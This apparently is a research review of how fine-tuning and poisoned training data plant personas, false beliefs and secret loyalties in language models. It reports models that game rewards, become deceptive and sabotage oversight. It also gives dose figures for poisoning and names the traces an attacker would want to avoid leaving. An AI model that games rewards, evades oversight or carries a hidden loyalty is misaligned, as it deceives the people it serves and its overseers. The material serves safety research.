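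The team's explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, because its training text contains many. Some of them are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens those characters, since that makes the training examples easier to predict, and the rest of their personality comes along too. We can write this as a mixture:

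P(answer | question) = w₁P₁(answer | question) + w₂P₂(answer | question) + …

Each P describes the answers one character would produce, and each w is the weight the model gives that character. Suppose a helpful assistant has a weight of 99.9% and gives harmful answers 1% of the time, while a villain has a weight of 0.1% and gives them 80% of the time. The model then gives harmful answers about 1.1% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the villain's weight to 30%, that rate rises to about 25%, and it rises on every subject, including those no training example mentioned.

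These numbers are invented, but they show why a behavior could take fewer examples to teach if it is coherent. The examples only have to change a few weights, even if many different outputs depend on them. The Bayesian account still applies, with prior odds assigned to characters instead of individual responses.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for its answers. Fine-tuning examples contain whole answers, which could carry subtle traces of a malicious author. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for wrong answers, it still became broadly misaligned. They take this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify". Some of the models trained this way also began to refer to other personas, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

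If fine-tuning selects an existing character, traces of that character should be present before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this most directly. The persona subspace is a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. The paper extracts these directions before any misaligned model exists, so they can't be a by-product of the harmful training, and compares their effect with that of random directions.

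In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the characters' origin in the training text. They studied four open models and found that steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This shows that the texts are associated with the features, but testing whether the texts created them would require retraining the model without those texts.

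### Where the effect is weak or missing

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found no such effect when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The persona account fits this result well, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a security class, so training on those examples doesn't favor a villainous persona over a helpful one.

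*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this when they repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the normal version, so the loss of trained refusals can't be the main cause in that model.

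Other results fit the idea of a single villain less well. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but it did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Even among the broadly misaligned models, misbehavior varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No model's pattern matched the effect of any single feature. The training probably strengthens a mixture of traits that depends on the subject of the data.

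Harmful fine-tuning could also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the assistant toward harmful characters from a breakdown in how the model represents characters in general. It proposes a test that would combine harmful fine-tuning with a second training objective that keeps the model's answers in other personas unchanged. If the assistant still became malicious, that would show the shift can happen without the breakdown.

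Wang and colleagues may understate such a breakdown because they replaced incoherent answers with new samples and, in the reinforcement learning runs, picked a point in training before the model became very incoherent. This is reasonable for measuring malice separately from confusion, but a model losing a coherent character would presumably produce some of the answers they left out.

Ordinary political leanings also spread unevenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on liberal and conservative conversations, then testing them on direct political questions, broader questions about their worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The shifts shrank as the questions moved further from the training data, though they still affected the gender task. If the training had simply selected a liberal or conservative character, we would expect the shifts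 to fade less.

### Millions of documents about misbehaving AI

An attacker could also try to give a model a persona by training it on descriptions of that persona. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to game its reward but contain no examples of it doing so (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Depending on the documents, this training could make a model game its reward more or less often.

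In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this on a far larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For two of the models they added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or roughly 1%. The documents show AI systems facing dilemmas, and the systems choose a harmful action in one set and choose well in the other.

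The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. They had written documents about 2,671 of these and held back the rest. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | 45% | 40% |
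| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI hardly worked. There were about 2,780 of them for each covered scenario, or some 7.4 million in all, but the model chose the action they described only half the time, which is no better than chance. They had no effect on the held-back scenarios. The same amount of text about well-behaved AI produced a large change that carried over to new scenarios. The documents in both sets explain why the AI rejected the alternative, so neither the amount of text nor the format accounts for the difference.

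This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a villainous persona is always easy to select. In GPT-4o, a few thousand bad answers had more effect than millions of documents did here. But GPT-4o is a much more capable model, and its training examples were its own replies to users, whereas these documents describe other AI systems. In the agent experiment of Hu, Hu and colleagues, by contrast, stating a rule worked far better than demonstrating it. The best way to plant a behavior may depend on whether it is a specific action or a general character.

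After post-training, the model with added documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for later training to target. But some of their other set-ups, which added the documents near the end, left the finished model more misaligned.

Late documents also had a larger effect on the pretrained model, even though the researchers used only 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth of the amount in the main runs. So the main runs used much more than the behavior needed. But 500 million tokens is still about 1,200 times the amount that was enough to produce gibberish, and the experiment gives no evidence that it's close to the minimum.

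### Lowering the number of documents step by step

Planted beliefs are a useful test of coherence, because a real belief changes a model's answers to questions that never mention it. They are also a rare case where researchers reduced the number of documents in stages. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on documents that treat a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They usually used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

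They also tried 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens). At 10,000, the models already held the more plausible claims firmly when asked about them directly, so the usual number of documents was about four times what this test required. More documents kept strengthening belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

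Implanting a belief therefore took 8 to 40 times as many documents as the 250 used to produce gibberish, but only about 2 to 12 times as many tokens. Even the token ratio is rough, because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained assistant and trained only a small set of added parameters.

In another series, they used fewer distinct documents but repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. This made little difference for the more plausible claims. For one implausible claim, about a detail of programming, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 reduced the belief rate from 80% to 50%. If the number of times the model updates on a claim is what matters, a plausible belief may therefore need fewer distinct documents than a document count suggests. Souly and colleagues suspected the same of their backdoors.

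Variety had a different effect when the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Sets with little variety were enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked. They were much less effective when the model had to apply the claim indirectly, for example by estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. So an attacker who wants a model to apply a belief consistently needs varied documents more than a larger number of similar ones.

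The probability that the untrained model assigned to a false claim explained around 60% of the variation in success on most tests, as we would expect from the account based on prior knowledge.

The models kept many of the planted beliefs after being told that their training had included something false, and through four turns of argument with another model. They were less consistent about the implausible ones. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

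Smaller models have trouble extending a planted belief to related beliefs without changing unrelated ones. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed some unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its unrelated beliefs more stable, but the planted belief didn't always spread far.

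A few hundred documents per fact may also produce weaker beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on multiple facts, using roughly 200 to 500 documents for each and stating the fact in the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs were less resistant to pushback than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. The two methods also differ in how they present the fact, so the number of documents may not be the reason.

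### Hidden loyalties

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a set of models for testing tools that detect hidden behaviors. They trained Llama 3.3 to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviors, ranging from flattery to secret loyalty to a country. One kind of training data was 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behavior.

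Both amounts were enough, but the team wanted to build working models and did not need to find the smallest amount that would work. They tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and every model showed that behavior more than the untrained Llama did.

Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, using criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than plain Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An amount of data that is enough for one model or test may be too little for another.

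The models also had help that an attacker couldn't count on. During testing, a system prompt identified each one by name as the fictional assistant but didn't describe how that assistant behaves. A poisoned commercial model would need to show the behavior under its normal identity.

Lamerton and Roger came closer to a real agenda by training models on 60,237 conversations to be loyal to a politician. In some conversations, the model encouraged a user with extreme views to act on them. In others it refused, either because the user held no such views or because someone other than the politician would benefit. On new conversations written by a different model, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time, with almost no difference between models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their simple backdoor reached 100% after 896 samples, so the loyalty appears to need about 67 times as much data.

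That ratio is smaller if the backdoor also has to avoid activating without its trigger. After about 1,000 samples, the model gave the planted response to 21% of inputs that didn't contain the trigger, and this fell to 1% by 16,000 samples. The loyalty models wrongly encouraged users without the relevant views about 2% of the time. If both behaviors must be this selective, the loyalty may have needed only about four times as much data as the backdoor.

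Much of the loyalty data also went into teaching the model when to refuse. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without any refusal examples showed the loyalty slightly more often, 77% of the time, but it also wrongly favored other politicians in 19% of tests. Most of these politicians shared political characteristics with the intended one. The model easily learned a general partisan leaning, and the refusal examples narrowed it to one person.

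Lamerton and Roger lowered the poisoning rate from 12.5% to 3.1% by adding clean data, while keeping the model's exposure to poison at about 48,000 samples. The loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of the new conversations, with no clear trend as the rate fell. These results suggest that the share of poisoned data matters little for a loyalty, as for simpler backdoors, but they don't show how few poisoned samples would be enough.

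The table compares the amounts used in these experiments with what the researchers found when they used less.

| Study | Planted behavior | Main amount used | Result with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, OpenAI | General ill will | 6,000 bad answers | Appeared with 1,500 for health, 4,500 for code |
| Tice and colleagues | Misbehaving as an AI | About 7.4 million documents | Less than a tenth had a larger effect when added late |
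| Slocum and colleagues | One false belief | 40,000 documents | Appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviors | 3,000 conversations or 40,000 documents | No series of smaller doses |
| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to one politician | 60,237 conversations, including refusals | Lower rates, but a similar number of exposures |

### One shift or a surface imitation?

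A few documents might be enough to plant a persona because a single change in the model can produce many different outputs. Alternatively, they might teach the model to imitate the persona only in situations like those in the training data. There is good evidence for the first explanation in the case of general ill will, where steering one feature can reproduce the effect. It should also hold for other characters that appear often in ordinary text, such as the 19th-century writer that outdated bird names brought out in *Homeopathic Learning*. Lamerton and Roger mention related work by Betley and colleagues on backdoors that emerge from individually harmless training examples.

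The evidence of imitation is stronger for loyalties. Lamerton and Roger also had an automated auditor hold its own conversations with their models. The three models trained at lower poisoning rates had shown the loyalty in more than half of the new test conversations, but they showed it in only 3 of 300 audits. In most of the audits, the auditor didn't know both the politician and the condition, so it may seldom have created the right situation. Even when it knew both, these models didn't show the loyalty in most audits. The researchers concede that fine-tuning seems to have produced "an especially narrow behaviour", and think an attacker with better data could do more.

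Narrow training can leave other signs that the new material isn't well integrated, and an attacker would want to avoid them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found strong biases in the internal activity of such models, from which they could identify the subject of the fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues had to mix in ordinary web text and tag the synthetic documents to stop their models from bringing up the planted fact when answering unrelated questions.

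None of these experiments tests whether a persona lasts through a long task. Wang and colleagues scored answers to separate questions, and Tice and colleagues had their models choose between two options. Two models could get the same score on single questions even if only one behaved as if it had a lasting aim. Suppose the villain has a weight of 30% in each model's mixture of characters. If the first model in effect settles on a character at the start of a conversation, 30% of its ten-turn conversations will be malicious throughout. If the second picks a character again for each answer, only about six in a million will be.

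Even a model that consistently acted like a villain wouldn't necessarily have an agenda. To act on a secret loyalty over months of work, a model would have to notice opportunities, hide its intentions and pass up small gains that might expose it. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls this a sophisticated secret loyalty and considers current models incapable of it. The report also says it's unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could ever instill one, because the necessary changes to the model's behavior may be too precise for an indirect method. But it says that poisoned data that creates only a simple bias in today's models might produce scheming in more capable ones. If so, the model would get the abilities needed for an agenda from its ordinary training, and the poisoned documents would only have to supply the goal.
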